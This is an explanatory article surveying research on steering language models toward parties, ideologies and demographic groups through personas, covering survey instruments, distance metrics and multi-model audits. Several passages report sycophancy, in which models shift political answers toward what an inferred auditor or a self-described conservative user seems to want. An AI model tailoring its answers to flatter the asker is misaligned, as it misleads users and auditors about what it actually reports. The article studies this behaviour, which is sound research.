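# Steering language model outputs toward political and ideological attributes

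## What it means to steer a model toward a political attribute

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Steering such a model toward a political attribute means making its outputs reflect a chosen party, ideology or group. A user can do this by asking for the answer a Republican would give. A developer can train the model further on conservative newspapers, and a researcher can alter the numbers inside the network while it writes. Uses include personalised assistants and simulated respondents on whom pollsters can test questionnaires. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues warn in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that the same ability could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers.

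### How a model comes to give political answers

Developers build a model in two stages. During pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it is given half an editorial, for example, it writes the other half. During post-training, developers train the base model on example dialogues and on people's preferences between competing answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. Either stage can influence the model's political leanings, because the people who wrote the text and those who rated the answers had their own opinions.

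The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. It often begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that the company running the service writes and the user rarely sees. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* that a platform can also derive such instructions from a user's earlier sessions. In their experiments, they replaced the usual system prompt with a persona, a description of a person whose views the model is to express. Each persona was 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe".

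A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt. A researcher who poses a question with options A, B and C can read the probabilities of those options, or ask the question many times and count the answers. Both methods give a distribution of answers that the researcher can compare with the distribution in a human population. The model's default lean is the political position of its answers when the prompt requests no attribute. Its steerability is how well its outputs match an attribute that someone requests. Default lean does not necessarily predict steerability. A model that leans left by default may still imitate a conservative well, and the answers of a model with a centrist default may hardly change on request.

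### Party, ideology and demographic attributes

Party is the political organisation a person identifies with, and ideology is a position such as liberal or conservative. Surveys record them separately. For example, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks respondents for their party and also places them on a five-step scale from very conservative to very liberal. A moderate Democrat and a very liberal Democrat may disagree about many policies, so a model given only the word "Democrat" has a wide range of views to cover.

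Demographic attributes such as race, religion, gender, age and education correlate with political opinions but don't specify them, so a model steered by one of these attributes has to supply the opinions. Some personas combine a trait with a stance. A persona is congruous if its stance is the more common one among people with its trait, such as a white evangelical Christian who opposes abortion, and incongruous if its stance is the less common one, such as a white evangelical who wants abortion to stay legal.

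### The instruments

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, on subjects from guns to privacy and health. Pew releases individual answers with the respondents' demographic details, so the dataset gives the distribution of answers for the US public and for 60 groups within it. To get a model's distribution, the researchers read the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, excluded refusals and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They told the model which group to represent through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short free-text biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member.

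GlobalOpinionQA does the same for countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the dataset from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. They posed each question first as written, then with a preface asking how someone from a named country would respond.

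Political compass questionnaires come with no such human answers. They place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The best-known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Its scoring formula is proprietary. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the test's website. They found that 18 propositions count toward the economic axis, 43 toward the social axis and one toward neither. They caution that the centre of the compass need not be where the average citizen of any country stands.

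Voting advice applications are websites that match voters with parties by putting the same policy statements to both. They offer a firmer reference point because a researcher can compare a model's answers with those of actual parties instead of with a test designer's idea of the left. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) collected 239 such statements from seven European countries, along with the parties' answers.

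The remaining approach drops the answer options and has people or another model judge what the model writes. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) builds 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by a blank, from requests that real users typed into chatbots. Filling the blank with 212 issues, each in neutral, positive and negative phrasing, gives 2.49 million prompts. The neutral phrasings are used to measure a model's default stance, and the other two to test whether a user can shift it. Llama 3.1 70B grades each text on a five-step scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical. The researchers checked its grades against 500 responses that two of them had labelled by hand. Most of its errors confused wholly one-sided texts with mostly one-sided ones, and it almost never took a favourable text for a critical one.

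### Two measures that disagree

Once a model has produced a distribution of answers, researchers have to decide what counts as matching a group's answers. The simplest test is whether the model's most likely answer is also the group's most common one. A stricter test compares the model's whole distribution with the group's. The two tests can give very different results.

Suppose that a group splits 50/30/20 over a three-option question. Model A puts all its probability on the first option. Model B splits 40/45/15.

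| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Top answer matches | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% | 30% | 20% | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Model B | 40% | 45% | 15% | No | 0.13 |

Jensen-Shannon distance measures the difference between two probability distributions, P and Q. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from zero, when they are identical, to one, when they have no answers in common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far each distribution departs from their average, M. For P, this is KL(P‖M) = Σ p log₂(p/m). The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the mean of the two divergences.

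For Model A, the average distribution is 75/15/10. The group's distribution diverges from this average by 0.208 and the model's by 0.415. The mean of the two divergences is 0.311, and its square root, the distance, is 0.56. For Model B, the average is 45/37.5/17.5, the divergences are only 0.018 and 0.017, and the distance is 0.13. Model A does better than Model B on the top answer but much worse on the full distribution.

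Real models have behaved like Model A. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. Judged by its top answers, it would have seemed highly representative of Democrats, but its answers didn't reflect the disagreement among them. Steering can produce the same effect. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave 73.9% of its probability to "morally unacceptable", the answer that about 31% of Russians gave. When the question didn't mention Russians, the figure was 0.8%, so the prompt moved the model in the right direction but far past the target.

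Durmus and colleagues report similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that always answers "not at all", yet both get the worst possible score. OpinionQA instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the probability has to move. OpinionQA divides this distance by the largest possible distance, subtracts the result from one and averages over questions, so an alignment of one is a perfect match. If the three options in the invented example are treated as an ordered scale, Model A scores 0.65 and Model B scores 0.925.

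OpinionQA's steerability score measures this same alignment after the prompt names the group. OpinionQA names the group in three ways and uses the best result for each question, so the score is an upper bound on what any one way of naming the group would achieve.

Two further measures of movement are displacement, which is how far steering moves an answer from the default lean, and proximity, which is how close the answer ends to the target. Bućan and colleagues show that the two can rank directions differently when the default is off-centre. For example, a hypothetical model might start at 65 on an economic scale where 100 is the far left and 0 the far right. A left-wing persona moves it to 95 and a right-wing persona moves it to 15. The right-wing persona has the larger displacement, 50 points against 30, but it stops 15 points short of its target, while the left-wing persona stops 5 points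 short. A study measuring displacement could therefore conclude that the model steers more easily to the right, while one measuring proximity could conclude the opposite from the same answers.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether Model A or Model B is better depends on the model's purpose. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model with Overton pluralism presents the full range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from a requested perspective. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If asked about gun control, the first model would set out several positions in one reply, the second would argue a gun owner's case on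 request, and the third would reproduce the population's split over a thousand runs.

Each aim has weaknesses. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and it can make a fringe view seem as credible as better-supported ones. Steerable pluralism can reduce a broad group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it needs a specified population to match, which a general-purpose chatbot does not obviously have.

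Steering toward a party combines the second aim with the third. "Republican" names a perspective, but Republicans disagree, so a faithful imitation of the group must give a spread of answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the three aims with the question of whose judgments define success: those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. OpinionQA can provide reference answers for a subgroup, and GlobalOpinionQA can provide them for a country. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists both as widely used tests of distributional alignment.

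### The dispute over forced choice

Most of these instruments make a model pick from a fixed list of answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argue that this tells us little about the model. Ten of the 12 earlier compass studies they reviewed used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, several of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Most of the invalid answers they read gave arguments for both sides.

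Changing the prompt's wording also moved GPT-3.5 on the compass, from (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the proposition to (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. On 19 of the test's 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but disagreed in open-ended writing. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's politics to the setting tested. However, the two models tested with reworded prompts stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, so the direction of their lean was stable even though its size varied.

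Ceron and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They reworded each statement, negated it, replaced it with its opposite and swapped the order of the answer labels, sampling 30 answers to every prompt. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, was about as consistent as human respondents when statements were reworded. It did much worse with negation, often failing to reverse its answer. On the statements where their answers passed every test, the larger models sided mostly with left-wing parties, but they also favoured law-and-order policies and had no consistent position on migration. The researchers conclude that such models have political biases but no worldview.

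The usual reply is that a study of steering does not need the model's true position, because it uses the same questions in the same format before and after steering, and the instrument's quirks affect both readings. Bućan and colleagues defend their measurements this way, as comparisons within one instrument. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more modest case for the compass as a consistent, tractable way to compare many models, and acknowledges that fixed choices miss the richness of open-ended answers.

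The evidence on prompts mostly supports the reply. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models under 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer format and other features for each persona condition. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. Personas moved Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized Google model, from −2.73 on the economic axis to +6.94 as a free-marketeer and −7.42 as a Marxist, and changing the language seldom altered the order of the personas. The smallest model scored near the centre whatever the persona, and its individual answers pointed in the requested direction no more often than chance, so a score near zero can mean that the questionnaire failed to measure anything.

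When researchers steer a model by training it on political text, a before-and-after comparison alone cannot show that the politics of the text caused the change. They also need to compare the result with a second model trained on neutral text. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that further training shifts compass scores, but that politically rich text does not shift them differently from neutral text.

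Recent studies increasingly combine formats. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asks the model five direct questions about each politician's post and also has it reply to or comment on the post. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open text to multiple choice because models may tend to agree with whatever statement they receive. But results from open-ended prompts also depend on how the prompts are written. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had people rank prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. Fill-in-the-blank prompts like IssueBench's ranked last, behind real prompts and model-written ones. They also gave different estimates of a model's stance, and when the request was meant to be neutral, they exaggerated the model's lean in the direction of the phrase in the blank.

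Displacement is measured from a model's default lean, but that default may depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 Pew questions on which the parties differ most. When the asker was anonymous, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. An asker who claimed to be an academic studying AI got nearly the same answers as an anonymous one. This fits the paper's explanation that a bare survey question already implies a researcher, and that models adjust their answers to what a researcher seems to expect.

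## How far instructions and personas move political answers

An outright instruction to hold certain views should move a model's answers further than a hint about who is asking. To test this, researchers give the model a fixed questionnaire under its ordinary system prompt and record its default position. They then replace the system prompt with a persona, ask the same questions in the same format, and score the new answers. The gap between the two positions is the displacement. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the persona remains in the prompt.

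### An audit of seven leading models

In July 2026, Bućan and colleagues published an audit of four American models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3) and three Chinese ones (Qwen3.6 Max Preview, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 and Kimi K2). They wrote three personas, from moderate to hardline, for each of four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian). The most extreme economic-left persona, for example, holds that every fortune is stolen and that production is moral only when everyone owns the means of production.

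The questionnaire had 70 statements with five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Its scoring rule converts the answers into positions on four scales from 0 to 100: economic (market to left), government (authority to liberty), society (tradition to progress) and diplomatic (nation to world). The main results use the economic and society scales. There were 13 conditions, including the unsteered baseline. Each of the seven models answered the 70 statements ten times in every condition, for a total of 63,700 responses.

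The main measure is dispersion, a model's average displacement over the 12 personas:

D = (1/12) × Σ √((e_c − e₀)² + (s_c − s₀)²)

Here e_c and s_c are the model's economic and society scores under persona c, averaged over the ten runs, and e₀ and s₀ are its scores without a persona. If a persona moves a model from (60, 60) to (90, 70), the displacement is √(30² + 10²), or about 32 points, which is close to the average for the models tested. Kimi K2 had the highest dispersion, 33.3, and DeepSeek the lowest, 24.0. Kimi, Qwen and GPT-5 moved about 20% more than the other four, but the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap too much for an exact ranking.

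Some of these differences may come from how often each model takes a position by default. Without a persona, Qwen chose the neutral answer 81.6% of the time and Gemini 6.4%. A model that usually answers neutrally has more answers that can change when a persona leads it to take a position.

The length of the personas does not explain the shifts in political position. A 228-word persona with no political content shifted DeepSeek's position by 3.9 points, while the four most extreme political personas shifted it by an average of 37.8 points.

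The researchers then divided the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, among its sources. The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic scale and 93% on the society scale, while the model explained 2.5% and 0.7%. The interaction between the two explained another 8% and 5%, meaning that some models responded more than others to particular personas. The persona's share is large partly because the researchers chose personas from opposite ends of each scale. The model's small share is more informative, because a model that refused to adopt the personas would have stood out from the rest.

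### Why another study found the reverse

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran a similar calculation and found that model identity explained almost all of the variance. They gave seven models three political questionnaires without any persona, introducing the questions in ten wordings. On the economic scale of 8Values, one of the questionnaires, model identity accounted for 98.1% of the variance and wording for 0.4%. Wording accounted for at most 1.7% on any scale.

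The two results are compatible, because a share of variance depends on what else the researchers varied. An invented example on a scale from 0 to 100 shows this:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, wording 1 | 60 | 70 |
| No persona, wording 2 | 61 | 71 |
| Left-wing persona | 85 | 95 |
| Right-wing persona | 5 | 15 |

The models are ten points apart in every row. This gap accounts for 99% of the variance in the first two rows, where changing the wording moves the scores by one point, but less than 2% in the last two, where the personas move them by 80 points. Sakhawat and colleagues measured something like the top half of the table, and Bućan and colleagues something like the bottom half. Models have different default leans that mostly persist when the wording changes, but a persona can move them far from those defaults.

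### Saturation, refusals and shared shifts

A more extreme persona did not always move a model's answers further. On the economic scale, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the intermediate one. When Bućan and colleagues measured displacement on both main scales together, only three models showed this reversal, because Kimi's and Qwen's answers kept moving on the society scale.

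The researchers argue that a model that only echoed its prompt would have kept moving, and they suggest that safety training or a limit on what the model has learned may hold it back. They accept that the prompts or the questionnaire could instead be at fault. A revolutionary might reject a mild proposal to regulate markets that a social democrat would support, and so score as less left-wing. The audit does not show which of these explanations is correct.

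Refusals were rare. In the main data, only ten answers remained missing after a retry, and six of those were refusals. Because the format required an answer, the researchers also ran a small check in which the prompt explicitly allowed DeepSeek to refuse. It refused five of 420 times (1.2%). They did not repeat the check on the other six models. Neutral answers fell from 38% of responses at baseline to 2% under the most extreme left-wing persona.

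The models also changed their answers to the same statements. For each model, the researchers subtracted the default answer to each of the 70 statements from the steered answer. They then compared these shifts between every pair of models using a rank correlation, which is one when two lists have the same order and around zero when they are unrelated. Under the most extreme authoritarian persona, the average correlation was 0.79. When the researchers randomly shuffled the shifts, the average exceeded about 0.05 only one time in twenty. All seven models moved in the same direction on roughly three-quarters of the statements.

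This agreement grew as the persona became more intense, from 0.46 for the moderate authoritarian to 0.77 and then 0.79. The models may agree because they were trained on similar text, or because some were trained on others' outputs. But a hardline persona also makes the answers to most of the statements easy to predict, so seven models that follow instructions well should give similar answers even if they have nothing else in common.

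### Whether models move more easily to the right

Several studies report that models respond more strongly to right-wing personas. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* describes the largest test, which used 200,000 short descriptions of invented people from PersonaHub, a public collection. Seven open models answered the Political Compass Test as each person, then took it again with the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" in front of every description.

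The right-authoritarian label moved Llama 3.1 70B by 4.7 points on the economic axis and 7.2 on the social axis, on scales from −10 to +10. The left-libertarian label moved it by only 1.0 and 1.9 points in the other direction. The paper attributes the difference to a ceiling effect, since the models' answers were already left-libertarian and had little room to move further.

That cannot be the whole explanation for the smaller models. The left-libertarian label moved Qwen2.5 7B 2.8 points to the economic right, further right than the right-authoritarian label did. The model may have associated the word "libertarian" with free markets, as Americans often do.

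For models that understand the label, the ceiling argument depends on the difference between how far a persona moves the model and how close the model ends up to the target. Suppose a model's default is −4 on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). A left-wing persona moves it to −9, and a right-wing persona moves it to +6. The right-wing persona moves the model farther, ten points against five, but the left-wing persona leaves it one point from its target instead of four. The left-wing persona covers 83% of the distance available to it, and the right-wing persona covers 71%.

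Bućan and colleagues found this pattern on the economic scale, though not on the society scale. Their figures for the most extreme personas, averaged over the seven models, are:

| Persona | Displacement | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they were further from the right-wing target than from the left-wing one. Right-wing personas moved the models more than left-wing personas did, but left them further from the target. The authoritarian persona, by contrast, both moved the models more than the libertarian persona did and brought them closer to the target.

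Starting positions explain only part of the asymmetry, although Bućan and colleagues attribute all of it to them. On the government scale, where 0 is full authority and 100 is full liberty, the models began near the middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them 49.9 points, or 89% of the distance available, while the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 points, or 67%. The remaining difference could be a real readiness to give authoritarian answers, or it could come from the personas themselves. The study used a single text for each direction and intensity, and the authoritarian text may have been more explicit than the libertarian one.

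### Model size and the detail of the persona

In a September 2026 study of four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, Debevc and colleagues analyzed individual answers as well as final positions. They calculated the share of Political Compass propositions on which a model's most likely answer pointed toward the quadrant its persona requested. A model that ignores the propositions scores 0.50. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each cell shows the economic share first and the social share second.

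| Persona | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.89 |
| Libertarian right | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.68 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.46 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.75 |

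The larger models followed almost every persona better. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern. The right-authoritarian label moved Llama 3.1 8B by 3.7 points on the social axis, about half as far as it moved the 70B version. Larger models also responded more to descriptions that had no added label. When Qwen2.5 7B played the 200,000 invented people, its positions covered 14% of the compass's area, compared with 37% for the 72B version. Personas connected with business tended to land further to the economic right, and those connected with history further to the left.

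Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B's answers leaned toward the libertarian left on 71% of the economic propositions and 70% of the social ones, and toward the authoritarian right on the other 29% and 30%. The authoritarian-right persona raised the authoritarian-right shares by 48 and 51 percentage points. The libertarian-left persona raised the libertarian-left shares by only 13 and 24 points, but its answers ended closer to its target on both economic and social questions. Bućan and colleagues found the opposite on social questions. The evidence supports a general claim that personas move answers further toward the right and toward authority, but not one about which personas end closer to their targets.

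Debevc and colleagues also compared short personas, which gave little more than an ideological label, with longer ones that spelled out economic and social principles. The longer personas generally pushed the larger models further toward the extremes but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. A likely reason is that small models cannot apply a long description to each new proposition, though differences in training may also play a part.

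Giving Gemma 3 27B a centrist persona mostly made it express its usual opinions more mildly, an effect that its average position would have hidden. The share of its answers to economic propositions that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of the answers still leaned toward the libertarian left, compared with 71% before. The direction of its answers to social propositions hardly changed.

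### Steering toward actual parties

The corners of the compass don't correspond to real parties. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting advice application, to measure how close a persona's answers come to a real party's. They asked six commercial models to agree, disagree or stay neutral on 418 policy statements from 11 elections, and compared the responses with those the parties themselves had submitted. An answer earns one point if it matches the party's, half a point if it is one step away, and nothing if it contradicts it. The average is the percentage of agreement.

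The personas were the parties' leaders in the German parliament, described by name, party, gender, year of birth and education. An earlier version of *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) gives the full results for GPT-3.5 when the prompt began with "You are" and the politician's name:

| Leader's party | Agreement with that party by default | Agreement under the persona | Party closest to the steered answers |
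|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | 65.4% | Greens (67.1%) |
| Greens | 63.5% | 70.0% | Greens |
| SPD (social democrats) | 61.6% | 66.7% | Greens (68.2%) |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | 61.0% | FDP |
| CDU-CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | 67.8% | CDU-CSU |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 55.9% | CDU-CSU (63.8%) |

Every persona moved the answers toward its intended party, but that party became the best match in only three of six cases. The AfD persona's answers were closer to those of a mainstream conservative. Its 55.9% agreement with the AfD is low, since a model that answered "neutral" to everything would score at least 50% with any party. As on the compass, a larger shift did not always mean a closer match. The conservative persona gained 13 points and the Green persona only 6.5, but the Green persona finished closer to its party.

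The models may have fallen short partly because they didn't know the parties' positions. When Batzner and colleagues asked for these positions directly, the answers were often wrong, especially for centrist parties. GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ shifted their answers more than Claude 3 Sonnet did. The most popular imitation of the AfD leader Alice Weidel on Character.ai, a site where users chat with invented and real characters, agreed with the party on only 58% of the test.

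Batzner and colleagues also tried prompts that began with "I am", which made the politician the user instead of the role the model was asked to play. They expected the model to keep more of its default lean with these prompts, but in the 2024 results the two forms had nearly the same effect. The researchers conclude that the models adapt to a persona and that "sycophancy", flattering users by agreeing with them, is the wrong word for it. The finding can equally be read as less reassuring, because a user who mentions being a conservative has not asked for conservative answers, and GPT-3.5 treated that remark much like an instruction to play the part. Törnberg and Schimmel saw a comparable response in six newer models when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

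### Changes that nobody requested

A persona can also change answers on subjects outside its description. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues argue in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) that such changes, which they call side effects, make recent models less steerable than they appear. Bućan and colleagues summarise the argument as being that requested changes in behaviour tend to bring unrequested ones.

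In a follow-up experiment, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas that combined an economic position with a view of government power but did not mention tradition or progress. The models' society scores still varied by 32 to 62 points across personas, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic scale, which the personas did address. Every model scored in the traditional half of the society scale with the right-wing authoritarian persona and in the progressive half with the other three, including the left-wing authoritarian.

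Asking outright for an unusual combination of positions helped only in part. In a second follow-up, the personas specified both an economic and a social position. All seven models came closer to the familiar pairings (left with progressive, right with traditional) than to left with traditional or right with progressive, by an average of 6 to 13 points. Such bundling may be realistic when simulating a typical voter, but with a user who is economically left-wing and socially traditional, the assistant will keep drifting toward opinions the user doesn't hold.

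The authoritarian left is the clearest failure in the Gemma and Qwen results. When models were asked to take this position, an average of 74% of their economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of their social answers were authoritarian. These averages exclude the smallest Gemma model, which answered at chance throughout. An automatic search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the models' written explanations, so refusals were not the cause. Debevc and colleagues read some of these explanations and found that Gemma 3 27B had rejected a claim of racial superiority in the name of socialist equality, and "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation.

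Those are reasonable things for a left-wing authoritarian to say, which suggests that the test is partly at fault. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the positions of unsteered models on several questionnaires. The social axis of the Political Compass correlated at 0.72 with a separate measure of cultural progressivism and at only 0.03 with one of support for authority. A persona that favours a powerful state and progressive morals may therefore score as libertarian even when the model plays it well. The questionnaire in Bućan and colleagues' audit has a related flaw, since a single answer can count toward more than one scale, which alone could produce some of the side effects they found.

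Shifts in a model's questionnaire answers may also not carry over to other tasks. Debevc and colleagues had the same models judge whether 13,320 texts were hateful toward groups such as Muslims, women or white people. Political personas that had moved compass scores by several points changed the estimated probability of hate only modestly, while model size and the targeted group affected the results more. Sakhawat and colleagues likewise found no significant link between the default political leanings of 26 models and their errors in rating the political slant of 1,063 news articles, although 26 models are too few to rule out a weak link.

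## Party and ideology compared with race, religion, gender and other attributes

A model's political answers usually change more when the prompt names a party or an ideology than when it names a race, a gender or a level of education. Studies disagree about whether the new answers are also closer to those of the named group. In some, political attributes are the easiest to steer toward, and in others they are among the hardest. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the prompt states the opinion the model should express or names only the group and leaves the model to infer what its members think.

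### When the prompt states the opinion

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) built personas that combined a demographic label (liberal or conservative, white or black, male or female) with a stance on a public issue. One persona might be a political liberal who wants a much larger military. The model had to produce statements that this person would agree with and other people would not. The prompt stated the opinion, so the model only had to argue for it.

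The 60 stances, 20 each for politics, race and gender, came from the Pew polls in OpinionQA. For each question, the researchers took the answers at the two ends of the scale and kept those on which the paired groups differed most. They dropped stances that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents shared. They also dropped any that fewer than 5% of one group held, because a persona combining that group and stance might be contradictory or very rare.

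Each stance appeared in five prompts. One had no label, and the other four placed each of the two labels either before or after the stance. Seven models wrote 50 statements for every prompt, for a total of 105,000. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and six versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 or 70 billion parameters. All seven date from 2023, so the scores come from models that are now several generations old.

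GPT-4 compared each statement with the requested stance and its opposite, and chose the one that the statement was more likely to support. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that GPT-4 matched to the requested stance. As a check, 35 American crowdworkers labelled 1,200 of the statements. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 96.3% against theirs, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81. The check left out ambiguous statements, which probably raised both scores a little.

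Some of the remaining disagreements were about emphasis. One statement supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but only with a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 classified it as supporting a path to citizenship, while the crowdworkers thought it more typical of someone who wants stricter enforcement.

Averaged over the seven models, the scores were:

| Subject of the persona | No label | Congruous label | Incongruous label | Gap between congruous and incongruous |
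|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

Politics scores highest when the label and the stance fit together and lowest when they conflict. Liu and colleagues report an overall gap of 9.7 points, the average of the last column. Without politics, that average would be 6.3.

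The gap was widest for politics in all seven models. Politics also had the lowest average score on incongruous personas, but this result was less consistent, with politics lowest in four models and gender lowest in the other three. The difference in averages also comes largely from GPT-3.5, which scored at least 98% on incongruous personas about race and gender but 83.5% on those about politics. The six Llama models averaged 74.6% on politics and 74.7% on gender.

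### What the label contributes

Politics already scored highest in the column without labels, where the prompt mentioned no group, and adding a congruous label changed the scores by a point or less. The 92.5% therefore mainly reflects how easily the models could argue for the 20 political stances, and it is weak evidence of how well they imitate liberals and conservatives.

Some of the gender stances were much harder for the models to argue. When the prompt gave only the stance, the Llama models argued for a greatly enlarged military in 87–96% of their statements, depending on their training. Only 50–58% of their statements supported the view that higher standards for female candidates don't explain the shortage of women in high office. That stance contains a negation and a causal claim, and the models may simply have confused it with the opposite stance.

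An incongruous label had a much larger effect, lowering the political score by about 16 points from the score without a label, compared with 8 points for race and 6 for gender. Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the label. Most liberals oppose a larger military, so the word "liberal" makes a statement against military spending more likely, even when the prompt calls for the opposite. On this reading, models had trouble with incongruous political personas because they responded so strongly to political labels, so the low score is not evidence that ideology has little influence on them.

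The choice of stances probably enlarged the political gap. Liu and colleagues selected the questions that divided each pair of groups most, and liberals and conservatives disagree about same-sex marriage or Joe Biden far more than men and women disagree about most things. Among the political stances, those that divided people more also tended to produce larger gaps in the models, with human disagreement accounting for about a third of the variation (R² = 0.325).

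Larger models sometimes handled the conflict better. Four of the Llama models, from the Tulu 2 family, shared one set of training data, and their political gaps fell from 24 and 26 points at 7 billion parameters to 9 and 11 at 70 billion. Meta's own chat versions had gaps of about 15 points at both sizes.

Many people fit incongruous personas. Liu and colleagues calculated from a Pew survey that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

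### More steerable, less varied

The six Llama models had gone through three kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example dialogues. Direct preference optimisation adds training on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then trains the language model to score well on it. Average steerability was 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 87.8% with direct preference optimisation and 90.3% with reinforcement learning.

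Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised scores most, on average, for stances that are more common among liberals and women. The reinforcement-learning models scored higher on the view that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society (87.0% against 71.6%), while both methods scored 76.8% on the view that it is very bad. The reinforcement-learning models also scored higher on a path to citizenship (92.2% against 82.0%) but lower on border security and enforcement (79.8% against 84.0%). Scores also rose for some conservative stances, such as support for a larger military.

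These differences may not come from the training method, because the reinforcement-learning models were Meta's, while the others were Tulu 2 models trained on different data. A fair test would apply all three methods to the same examples.

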